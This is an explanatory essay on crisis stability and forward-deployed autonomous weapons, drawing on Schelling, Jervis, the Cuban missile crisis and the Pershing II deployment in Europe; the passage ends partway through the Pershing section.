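# Forward-deployed autonomous weapons and crisis stability between great powers

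## Crisis stability, offensive and defensive weapons, and levels of autonomy

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis believes it gains by attacking first. Strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s for nuclear bombers and missiles, but it applies to any weapon that one side might want to destroy, or to use, before the other side moves. Forward deployment means stationing forces near a rival's territory or forces in peacetime, usually on an ally's soil or in nearby waters. Great powers have long done this with troops, ships and missiles. They are now starting to do it with uncrewed vehicles, some of which can pick and attack targets on their own. Theory can clarify, but not settle, whether this makes war more likely once a crisis has begun.

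Suppose a great power places several hundred strike drones and uncrewed boats on an ally's islands, a short flight from a rival great power's coast. Its government truthfully says they are there to sink an invasion fleet. Then a collision at sea starts a crisis, and both sides go on alert. The rival's commanders know that the drones could hit ports and airfields on the mainland, and that they sit in a few depots where one missile salvo could destroy most of them. If the commanders wait and the drones are launched, they will face all of them at once. Officers on the islands can follow the same reasoning and must consider launching before they lose the chance, even though neither government wants a war. The example is simplified but plausible. Uncrewed forces are gathering around Taiwan, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026)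 reports on a December 2026 memo that is meant to speed up work on a new American command for such weapons.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The classic analysis of this predicament is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, and later made a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their own guesses about each other. The paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is.

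Schelling used a small game to test the intuition that mutual fear of surprise attack builds until one side strikes. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each player also has a known chance of attacking when he should not, through madness, a mistake or a misjudged interest. If that chance is 20 percent for both, a policy of waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait, and each can see that the other will. If one player's chance rises to 80 percent, attacking is worth 0.1 to the other player and waiting is worth −0.14, so the other player attacks. The unreliable player foresees this and attacks too. Rational fear therefore does not build gradually in this game. Unless the basic danger is large enough by itself to make one side strike, each side's fear of the other's fear adds nothing.

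This result is more reassuring than one might expect from Schelling's reputation, but it depends on both players knowing the two basic probabilities exactly and choosing by calculation. If the householder and the burglar each become more likely to shoot as they get more frightened, the spiral comes back.

Schelling then found a way for cool-headed governments to end up in the same place. A government relies on a warning system, and has to decide how much evidence of an incoming attack it will demand before it responds. If it demands a lot, it may miss a real attack, and if it demands little, it may launch its own forces on a false alarm. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly demand less evidence. That makes its own mistaken attack more likely, which gives the rival reason to relax its standard as well. When both adjust separately, they usually finish with more sensitive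 systems than they would have chosen together. (The arithmetic of false warnings has a grim history in automated air defence.)

Both states would benefit from agreeing to require stronger evidence of an attack before responding, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other complied. The standard of evidence is largely an instruction about future decisions, so a rival can't see it by looking at a radar station. Nor can a rival see the rules inside an autonomous weapon from the outside. Schelling thought a state might do better to visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

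### The strike threshold

The strike threshold measures how tempting a first strike is. It is the probability of an enemy attack above which a state expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. Let S be the loss from striking first and F the loss from absorbing the enemy's first blow, with the loss from peace set to zero. If the probability of an enemy attack is p, the expected loss is p × F from waiting and S from striking first. Striking first has the lower expected loss when p is greater than S divided by F.

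Suppose a government would lose 60 by striking first, 100 by absorbing the first blow, and nothing if neither side attacks. It then expects to lose less by striking only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 60 percent. At 50 percent, it expects to lose 50 by waiting, so it waits. Its rival then moves much of its firepower from distant bases to islands within the government's reach. This force is powerful, but an opening salvo can destroy it on the ground, which would make the rival's retaliation much weaker. The loss from striking first falls to 40, and the threshold falls to 40 percent. The government still puts the chance of attack at 50 percent, but it now strikes, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

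Schelling states the rule as odds. He divides the cost of attacking by mistake by the cost of failing to attack by mistake, which here gives 60 to 40 before the deployment and 40 to 60 after it. The figures are invented, and other deployments can push the threshold either way:

| Deployment near the rival | Rival's cost of striking first | Rival's cost of absorbing the first blow | Strike threshold |
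| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Potent but easy to destroy on the ground | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The same, and it adds to the damage if launched first | 40 | 125 | 32% |
| Dispersed, and able to survive a first strike | 80 | 100 | 80% |

The bottom row of the table gives the argument for forward deployment. Drones spread across hundreds of trucks and sheds make a first strike less attractive because no salvo can hit most of them. Much of the disagreement over such forces is about whether they belong in the second row or the fourth, which depends on practical details such as the number of launch sites and how quickly crews can move.

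The owner of highly vulnerable weapons also faces pressure to strike first because, as Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, commanders must use such weapons before the enemy attacks them. He added that this depends on where the weapons are vulnerable. Bombers or missiles that are easy to shoot down only after launch create no pressure to go first. A slow, cheap drone therefore doesn't endanger crisis stability just because air defences can shoot it down in flight, but five hundred of them in one warehouse do, because the enemy could destroy them before launch.

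### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, used the security dilemma to explain why states that are all content with the status quo often arm against each other. The dilemma is that many of the means by which one state makes itself safer make others less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its imports, but a navy that size also threatened other states' trade and colonies.

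Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is cheaper and easier with current weapons and terrain. The second is distinguishability, meaning whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The offence-defence balance depends on the relative spending needed for attack and defence, and on whether it is better to strike first. If a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival puts into attacking forces, an arms race is likely. If, with existing forces, it is better to strike first than to be struck first, a crisis is likely to turn into a war. In the summer of 1914, Europe's armies felt this pressure to strike first because each army's leaders believed that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilisation. The navies felt no comparable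 rush and prepared to defend themselves, because the admirals knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected fleets in harbour. The army leaders turned out to be wrong about the advantage of attack, but their belief still put them under pressure to move first.

The offence-defence balance is hard to judge even when the evidence is fresh. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, analysts saw that $20,000 missiles had destroyed half-million-dollar tanks and concluded that defence had regained the advantage. Jervis reported that further study allowed no firm judgment. That is a reason for caution about drawing a similar lesson from cheap drones.

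Crossing the two variables gave Jervis four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive weapons** | Doubly dangerous. Even contented states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and cautious states can live with each other. Most of history looks like this. |
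| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. An aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. |

He placed two nuclear powers with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other in the top left corner, and two that relied on missile submarines neither could find in the bottom right. A submarine's missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but could do little against the other side's submarines, so each side could build missile submarines without frightening the other into striking.

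### Which end of the weapon

The main objection to the scheme is that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German breakthrough in France in 1940, but a well-placed French armoured reserve might have turned it into a disaster for Germany. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. In 1932 German delegates called France's border forts offensive because forts can shelter an army preparing to advance.

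Jervis conceded much of this. He wrote that no simple definition exists and that in many cases nobody can tell whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. His partial answer was that some cases are still clear, and he offered tests for identifying them. Forces that cannot move, or cannot reach far into enemy territory, are mostly defensive. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Another test is whether a state would still want the weapon if its rival had none. France needed tanks because Germany had them, while Germany needed them to get through French lines whether or not France had tanks.

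Governments can sometimes act on such distinctions, as they did over island bases in the naval agreements of the 1920s. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The agreement gave Japan some safety from an American attack and limited the fleet that Japan could send far from home.

Jervis's answer is weaker for forward-deployed uncrewed weapons than it is in general. His best test is reach, which depends on where a weapon is based. A boat with a range of 200 kilometres is a coastal defence weapon in its home port but a threat to the rival's harbours when it sits 100 kilometres from them. He thought naval forces and tactical aircraft were the two hardest categories to classify, and most uncrewed weapons now fall into one or the other. Some cases are still clear. A short-range interceptor that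 can only hit incoming drones is hard to mistake for an invasion weapon, even if, like the Egyptian missiles, it could cover an invasion.

### How often fear of attack has started a war

Wars that began with first-strike fears appear to be rarer than this theory implies. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter reported that only three of the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 were preemptive, in the sense that the attacker struck mainly because it expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Fearon (1997) examined a longer period in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* and found mixed evidence at best for the broader claim that wars are more common when attack has the advantage.

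Preemptive attacks are rare partly for political reasons. In October 1973, with an Egyptian and Syrian attack hours away, Israel's prime minister Golda Meir turned down a preemptive air strike, largely to keep American support. In the worked example, losing allies is an extra penalty for striking first. Adding 20 for that loss to the 40 that a vulnerable forward force produces brings the threshold back to 60 percent. Uncrewed weapons may weaken this restraint, because a leader may expect less political damage from a strike that destroys only machines and kills nobody. They may equally reduce the pressure on the victim to hit back.

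Reiter's count is good evidence against the idea that great powers regularly go to war out of fear, but it has limits that matter for forward deployment. It leaves out crises that ended peacefully, so it cannot give the chance of war in a crisis where one side has a strong reason to strike first. It also misses dangers that governments recognised and removed. Jervis notes, for example, that vulnerable bombers and missiles were replaced partly because their danger was understood. One of the three wars Reiter counted was the First World War, so the low frequency is only limited comfort.

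The count also misses wars that a first-strike advantage helped cause without being the main motive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains this using the bargaining range, the set of peaceful deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 15. Each expects 50 minus 15 from a fight, so each will accept any deal that gives it at least 35. Every split between 35–65 and 65–35 keeps the peace. Now suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Each side expects 45 from attacking first, so only splits between 45–55 and 55–45 are acceptable to both. At an advantage of 16 points, no deal is left and preemption follows. At ten points, deals remain, but the range is a third of its original width, and a misjudgement that the two sides could once have absorbed may now start a war,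 which a historian would attribute to miscalculation.

### Degrees of autonomy

Uncrewed weapons differ in what the human does, though writers often use "drone", "uncrewed" and "autonomous" interchangeably. With a remotely piloted weapon, a person elsewhere steers and decides to fire. A supervised weapon finds and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon does so with nobody able to intervene.

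The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which also covers remotely operated armed platforms. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which can still act without one. The definition depends on the operator's role rather than technical sophistication, the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, so a fairly simple missile battery in automatic mode can qualify while a very advanced remotely piloted aircraft does not. Governments have not agreed on an international definition.

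Even the American wording is not settled. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has made one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a new text should also cover the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets to many weapons at once. On that view, a fleet of remotely piloted drones could count as an autonomous weapon if software chooses their targets.

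These levels of autonomy affect a crisis in different ways. Remote piloting keeps a person in the decision but needs a radio link, and CSIS notes that most current drones become useless once an enemy cuts it. An owner who expects jamming at the start of a war therefore has a reason to use such drones early, or to switch on whatever autonomy they have. Supervised autonomy lets a person veto the weapon's actions, but the veto is only useful if there is enough time to use it. Full autonomy removes the need for a link, but also the chance to recall the weapon when a message arrives from the rival government. The rival can photograph a drone on a runway but cannot see which mode its owner has set, so a cautious setting will not reassure a rival that assumes the worst.

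### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Accidental escalation comes from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that one side did not expect its rival to see as escalatory. If the targeting software on a patrol boat mistakes a coastguard cutter for a missile boat and fires, the escalation is accidental. If a commander moves uncrewed boats out of harbour to keep them safe, and the rival takes the move as the start of an attack, it is inadvertent. Better testing and a reliable off switch help prevent the first kind of escalation, but they would not help in the harbour example, where the boats worked as intended and the rival misinterpreted the move.

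Autonomous weapons make accidental escalation harder to distinguish from inadvertent escalation, because the human decision comes earlier. Suppose a government orders its drones to fire on any aircraft that crosses a certain line, and a drone fires on one without further human approval. The escalation is accidental if the drone misidentified the aircraft, and inadvertent if the drone applied the rule correctly but the government had misjudged how the rival would respond.

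Some governments might want the risk of escalation that autonomous weapons create. Schelling described a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a state starts a process that could end in a war neither side wants and leaves the rival to stop it by giving way. His extreme example was a box containing a roulette wheel that might set off total war on any given day and that its owner could not switch off. He thought the tactic might be less risky the more automatic the mechanism, since the rival gains nothing by testing the resolve of someone who has no choice to make. Drones with orders to fire on anything that crosses a line are uncomfortably similar to this box. But the threat works only if the rival understands it and has time to back away.

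### Four questions for any deployment

The theory leaves four questions open about any particular deployment. Much of the evidence on them comes from crewed or remotely piloted weapons, or from small wargames, so its relevance to autonomous weapons has to be inferred.

1. Does the rival read the weapons as offensive? The owner's stated purpose counts for little here. Range, location and numbers count for more.
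2. Does either side gain by striking first? This depends on whether the force can survive an opening salvo, and on what the attacker would pay in retaliation and lost support. Both sides need asking, since a vulnerable force can tempt its owner as well as its target.
3. How much time do leaders have to decide? In 1914 the race to mobilise ate up the days available for negotiation. Weapons close to a border, or weapons that respond by themselves, can leave minutes.
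4. Can rules or messages hold the crisis back? Governments have tried confidence-building measures, agreed practices such as notice of exercises or rules for encounters, which aim to reduce misreading without cutting arms. They work best on behaviour that the other side can observe, and the settings inside an autonomous weapon are not easy to observe.

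## Soviet missiles in Cuba and American missiles in Turkey, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Its most dangerous phase ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. The United States already had similar missiles in Turkey and Italy, so for a short time each great power had weapons on an ally's soil within about a quarter of an hour's flight of the other's capital. Historians now have once-secret papers and participants' accounts from both sides, so the crisis is an unusually good case for the four questions, though it involved human crews and nuclear warheads.

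### The two deployments

The American missiles came first. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower offered missiles to NATO allies who doubted American protection. Bernstein's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980) reports that most continental allies refused, many for fear of antagonising Moscow, and only Italy and Turkey accepted. John F. Kennedy inherited the agreement with Turkey and carried it out, although a congressional committee had instead urged him to send a Polaris missile submarine, which the Soviet Union would have struggled to find. A State Department official advised that cancelling the deployment might look weak after Khrushchev's hard line at the Vienna summit of June 1961.

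The United States sent fifteen Jupiter missiles to Turkey and thirty to Italy. They stood upright on open ground, and a sniper's bullet could disable one. Bernstein says they took hours to fire, though the design requirement was 15 minutes for a whole squadron. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, cites an account that Britain's Thors, a comparable missile, could be ready within 15 minutes during the crisis. Even a 15-minute launch would have been little help against Soviet missiles based nearby. Bernstein therefore concludes that the Jupiters were useful only for a first strike and would "draw, not deter, an attack".

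The Soviet plan for Cuba was larger than the American deployment in Turkey. It called for 24 launchers for the R-12 missile and 16 for the longer-range R-14, with two missiles for each launcher. Only the R-12s arrived before Kennedy announced a blockade.

| | R-12 in Cuba | R-14 planned for Cuba | Jupiter in Turkey and Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers | 24 | 16, none arrived | 45 |
| Range | 2,080 km | 4,500 km | 2,800 km |
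| Warhead | 1 megaton | 1 megaton | 1.4 megatons |
| Time needed to fire | 10 to 16 hours in late October | Sites unfinished | 15 minutes by design, hours according to Bernstein |
| Protection | Field sites with anti-aircraft guns | Fixed sites | None, upright in the open |

An R-12 launched from Cuba would have taken about 13 minutes to reach Washington. The American Jupiters in Turkey were about as far from Moscow, so the Soviet leadership faced a similar warning time. The Soviet missiles, however, took much longer to prepare for launch. The 51st Missile Division (1962), which ran the Soviet launch sites, attributed the delay mainly to a shortage of fuelling equipment and to warheads being kept in a depot up to 480 km away.

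The division also recorded how it responded to the danger of an air strike. On 24 October its officers started looking for new launch areas, though they lacked the parts to move quickly. On the night of 26 October the division drove one regiment's warheads from the depot to the launch sites, which cut that regiment's preparation time from 24 hours to 10. An American who had seen the convoy could reasonably have taken it for preparation to fire.

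According to the division, commanded by Major General Igor Statsenko, all 24 launchers were ready on 27 October. Norris gives only six to eight launchers, and attributes that figure to Statsenko as well. The two numbers may reflect different definitions of readiness, and Statsenko had reason to show his superiors a success. American analysts couldn't have settled the matter at the time. They estimated on 21 October, in a document printed in the U.S. State Department's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), that a fully ready site could fire a salvo in six to eight hours, which was faster than the Soviet crews could manage.

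### Defence of an ally or preparation for attack

Khrushchev presented the missiles as protection for Cuba, which had reason to want it because the United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Khrushchev also resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, quotes him as wanting the Americans to learn "just what it feels like to have enemy missiles pointing at you".

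The U.S. government saw the Soviet missiles in Cuba as an attacking force. In an evaluation that the State Department later published, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union meant to make Cuba "a prime strategic base". The missiles' range supported that judgment. A weapon meant only to stop a landing does not need to reach Washington, and the R-14s would have put some 92 million Americans within range.

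The same reasoning applied to the Jupiters, which the United States described as protection for NATO. According to Norris, American planners had aimed the 45 missiles at 45 of the 129 Soviet launch sites for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The Jupiter was too inaccurate to destroy hardened targets, as CSIS's *SM-78 Jupiter* notes, but most of those sites were unprotected. Soviet planners could therefore see that the Jupiters would probably not survive a Soviet attack and that they threatened the weapons the Soviet Union would need to retaliate in Europe.

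Kennedy was slow to see the parallel. On 16 October, in the first day's meetings of ExComm, his group of advisers, which he was secretly taping, he said that the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number of such missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied that it had. Kennedy knew about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and had asked in August what could be done to remove them, but he apparently did not think of them as the same sort of thing.

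ExComm also disagreed about whether the missiles in Cuba mattered militarily. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought the missiles changed the strategic balance substantially, but he thought they did not change it at all. The missile count supports the Joint Chiefs, because the Soviet Union had about 42 intercontinental missiles and 40 launchers in Cuba would nearly have doubled the number of missile launchers able to hit the United States. Norris's estimate of the overall nuclear balance supports McNamara. He estimates that the United States could have attacked with some 3,500 nuclear weapons against roughly 300 on the Soviet side, nearly all of them on bombers that would have had to get through American and Canadian air defences.

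McNamara was right that no Soviet leader could expect to disarm the United States with a few dozen more missiles. But the Joint Chiefs had a point about warning time, because the R-12s could reach 38 percent of B-52 bases. The Air Force reacted by keeping more B-52s in the air and scattering 183 shorter-range bombers over 32 airfields, so that a surprise attack would destroy fewer bombers.

The political effect was probably larger. Kennedy had publicly warned in September against putting such missiles in Cuba, and he told ExComm that doing nothing after that warning would increase the risks elsewhere. If he had said in September that he did not care about missiles in Cuba, the same launchers would have caused a smaller crisis.

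### Decisions made below the leaders on 27 October

By Saturday 27 October both leaders wanted a way out. On that day local officers came close to deciding the matter for them.

On the morning of 27 October 1962, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet air-defence crews had received permission to switch on their radars only the day before. Two generals in Cuba ordered the shot without asking Moscow, after they failed to reach the commander of Soviet forces there, General Issa Pliyev. In Washington, ExComm thought the Soviet government had escalated deliberately. Its members had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb the missile battery responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held off on the strike.

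The incident doesn't fit neatly into either accidental or inadvertent escalation, because the officers meant to fire but the government that would have suffered the consequences had not chosen to. Even the division's report is inconsistent about who was responsible, crediting the kill to the Cuban army in one passage and to Soviet forces in another.

Pliyev's forces also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion: 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, found that American planners discounted the possibility that the warheads were there. Analysts saw the Luna launchers, which could fire nuclear or conventional warheads, and mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. An American landing force would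 probably have come under nuclear attack, which its commanders did not expect.

Historians still dispute who could authorise the use of these weapons. In September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use them if the Americans attacked and he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said thirty years later that commanders had received the same permission orally before they left, and several of them supported his account. Others hold that Pliyev never had the authority. On 22 October Malinovsky told him to prepare to repel an invasion but excluded the nuclear warheads, and on 27 October he forbade their use without an order from Moscow.

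The second telegram suggests that Moscow feared its commanders might think they had permission, and nothing physical would have stopped them. The National Security Archive concludes that R-12 crews, by contrast, could not launch without codes from Moscow. A ban sent by telegram works only if the message arrives and officers under bombardment obey it.

In the third near miss, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Daily Kos (2003), reposting a National Security Archive summary, reports that the crew's orders allowed them to use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull. The US Navy had sent Moscow a notice explaining the depth-charge signals, but Soviet submariners later said it never reached them.

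B-59 surfaced that night with its batteries exhausted. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired cannon close by. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway and delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

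This version relies on the commander of another submarine, who was not there. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer aboard B-59, who placed the captain's outburst before the boat surfaced. Arkhipov, the only eyewitness from the conning tower to speak in public, did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part, but he said that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and believed that he was at war. The details are uncertain, but it seems safe to say that several officers thought a nuclear shot was possible.

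American control had weak points too. Kennedy had earlier forbidden the Air Force to load certain fighter-bombers in Europe with nuclear bombs that lacked electronic locks, and on 27 October his generals persuaded him to lift the ban. The same day, American fighters took off from Alaska to protect another U-2, which had strayed over Siberia. Blanton points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that the fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

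### How leaders gained time

Kennedy's most important choice was to begin with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, instead of the air strike that the Joint Chiefs wanted. On 21 October the general who would have run the strike told Kennedy that it would probably miss some of the known missiles. A strike would have destroyed most of the missiles, but one surviving R-12 could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in an American city.

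Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, favoured bombing but unintentionally made a strong case for waiting. By Norris's account, he predicted that the Soviet Union would respond by destroying the missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen next, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

Kennedy announced the blockade on the evening of 22 October, and it took effect on the 24th. The delay gave Khrushchev time to turn ships around before the US Navy had to stop them. The famous confrontation at the blockade line that day never took place, because the key ships were already more than 500 nautical miles away. Leaders on both sides had several more days to write letters and reconsider.

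Soviet crews used the delay to finish their launch sites, so the force that Kennedy might have bombed on 27 October was more dangerous than the one he had discovered. Enforcing the blockade also brought American destroyers into contact with the Soviet submarine B-59. But if Kennedy had ordered a strike on 22 October, he would not have learned that Khrushchev was willing to withdraw the missiles.

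American officials were considering a trade before Khrushchev demanded one. Notes from a White House meeting on 20 October, described by Unredacted (2012), show that an assistant secretary of defense had to study the problems of withdrawing missiles from Italy and Turkey. On 27 October, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove the Jupiter missiles. Many in ExComm feared that Turkey and other allies would feel abandoned. That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed in four or five months, as long as the promise stayed secret. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for a public American pledge not to invade.

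Only nine American officials knew of Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023). Secrecy let Kennedy make the concession without appearing to, while Khrushchev had to retreat in public. Because the surviving American participants did not fully acknowledge the deal until 1989, people drew a misleading lesson about firmness from the crisis for decades.

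Moscow and Washington both had to persuade allies who valued the weapons to give them up. Castro asked to keep the tactical warheads, which the Americans still hadn't found. But he had ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and Moscow decided it could not trust him with nuclear weapons. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December. Turkey's generals resisted giving up the Jupiters until Washington offered more military aid, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Polaris submarines replaced the Jupiters. American officials recognised that submarines far out at sea appealed less to the Turks, so one visited the port of Izmir to reassure them. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down in April 1963.

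In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis one of Khrushchev's letters had taken nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The hotline fixed that problem, but it would not have helped Savitsky, who had no reliable link to his own headquarters.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

American analysts could identify a Luna launcher in photographs but could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. Drones that can be used for either reconnaissance or attack pose the same problem. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also warns that an attack on equipment serving both conventional and nuclear forces could look like the start of a nuclear attack, for example if a rival's drones and nuclear missiles shared a command centre.

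The Soviet tactical warheads in Cuba could not deter an invasion because the Americans did not know they were there, so Khrushchev risked nuclear war without getting the deterrent benefit. Drones with orders to fire on anything that crosses a line would likewise fail to deter a rival if their owner kept the line secret, though publishing it would let the rival operate just short of it.

The evidence on local control is mixed. Software does not panic, and the technical locks on the R-12s were a better safeguard than the telegrams restricting the tactical warheads. A firm limit built into an autonomous weapon might similarly hold when an order would not. But a weapon programmed to return fire might have treated the cannon shells around B-59 as an attack. If the accounts are right, another officer prevented a launch there by disagreeing with the captain about what the searchlights meant.

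Vulnerable forward bases are likely to cause similar trouble, but leaders may not show the restraint they showed in 1962. Kennedy hesitated partly because one surviving missile could destroy a city. A few surviving conventional drones could not, so a commander who expects to destroy nine-tenths of them may well consider that a success. The decision to strike would therefore be easier, though the war would be less catastrophic at the start.

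The settlement also depended on the missiles being few and large enough to count. A spy plane found the launch sites, and the Soviet Union shipped all 42 missiles home on the open decks of its freighters, where American aircraft could photograph them. A government that promised to remove several thousand small drones from an ally's warehouses would have no comparably simple way to prove it had done so.

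## Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which travelled by truck, carried three warheads and could reach every capital in western Europe but not the continental United States. West European governments worried that an American president might hesitate to answer an SS-20 attack with missiles fired from the United States, because that would invite an attack on American cities. In December 1979 NATO therefore adopted the dual-track decision, under which it would station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles.

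The plan was to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless jets, across West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The talks achieved nothing before the deadline. By then the number of SS-20s had tripled, according to *Missiles in Europe*, in which the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argued for going ahead with the deployment. The first cruise missiles arrived in November 1983, the Pershing IIs followed within weeks, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985. On 8 December 1987, President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the White House (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*).

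### A fast missile and a slow one

The two American missiles are useful to compare because they had much the same purpose against the same rival but flew at very different speeds.

| | Pershing II | Ground-launched cruise missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned number | 108 | 464 |
| Range | 1,800 km | Up to 2,500 km |
| Time to cover that range | About 10 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Path | High arc, visible to radar | Very low, hard for radar to see |
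| Explosive power | 0.3 to 80 kilotons | 10 to 50 kilotons |

CSIS's *Pershing 2* explains that the Pershing II's warhead could manoeuvre as it fell, comparing radar echoes from the ground with a stored map of the target area. According to Weapons and Warfare, the cruise missile flew at only seven-tenths of the speed of sound. Sources disagree slightly on the number of Pershing IIs; Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch* gives 120 at three German bases, a figure that may include spares.

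The CIA's internal memo *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) explained why the new missile troubled Moscow so much more than the Pershing I it replaced. The Pershing I could not reach past the Polish-Soviet border, but the Pershing II could hit the western Soviet Union, and Soviet radars would detect it only eight to ten minutes before impact. It was also accurate and powerful enough to destroy buried command centres. The agency's arms control specialists thought that this threat to command centres worried Soviet planners most, and that public complaints about range and flight time served partly to hide that worry.

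Soviet officials objected to the cruise missiles too. At a Moscow conference in January 1983, one participant said that the Pershing II's short flight meant surprise and that cruise missiles "in great numbers also are first-strike weapons". The quotation comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Later in 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, wrote an angry letter to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, about the cruise missiles due at Greenham Common.

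The Soviet objection to the cruise missile is weaker than the objection to the Pershing II. An attacker who opened a war with several hundred cruise missiles would need them to go unnoticed for two hours or more, since a single sighting could bring retaliation while most were still in the air, so they were better suited to striking back. But a defender who doubted that its radars could detect low-flying missiles could not count on those two hours, so the cruise missile still posed a risk. Most strike drones today fly more like the cruise missile than the Pershing II, which gives leaders more time to respond if the drones are detected.

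### Whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow

Moscow is about 2,000 km from the German bases, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board stated that the Pershing II, with an official range of 1,800 km, could not reach it. But Warsaw Pact sources credited the missile with a range of 2,500 km and a warhead that could burrow into the earth. They had some reason to believe the longer range, since the CIA noted that the manufacturer had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km and that Soviet officials knew this.

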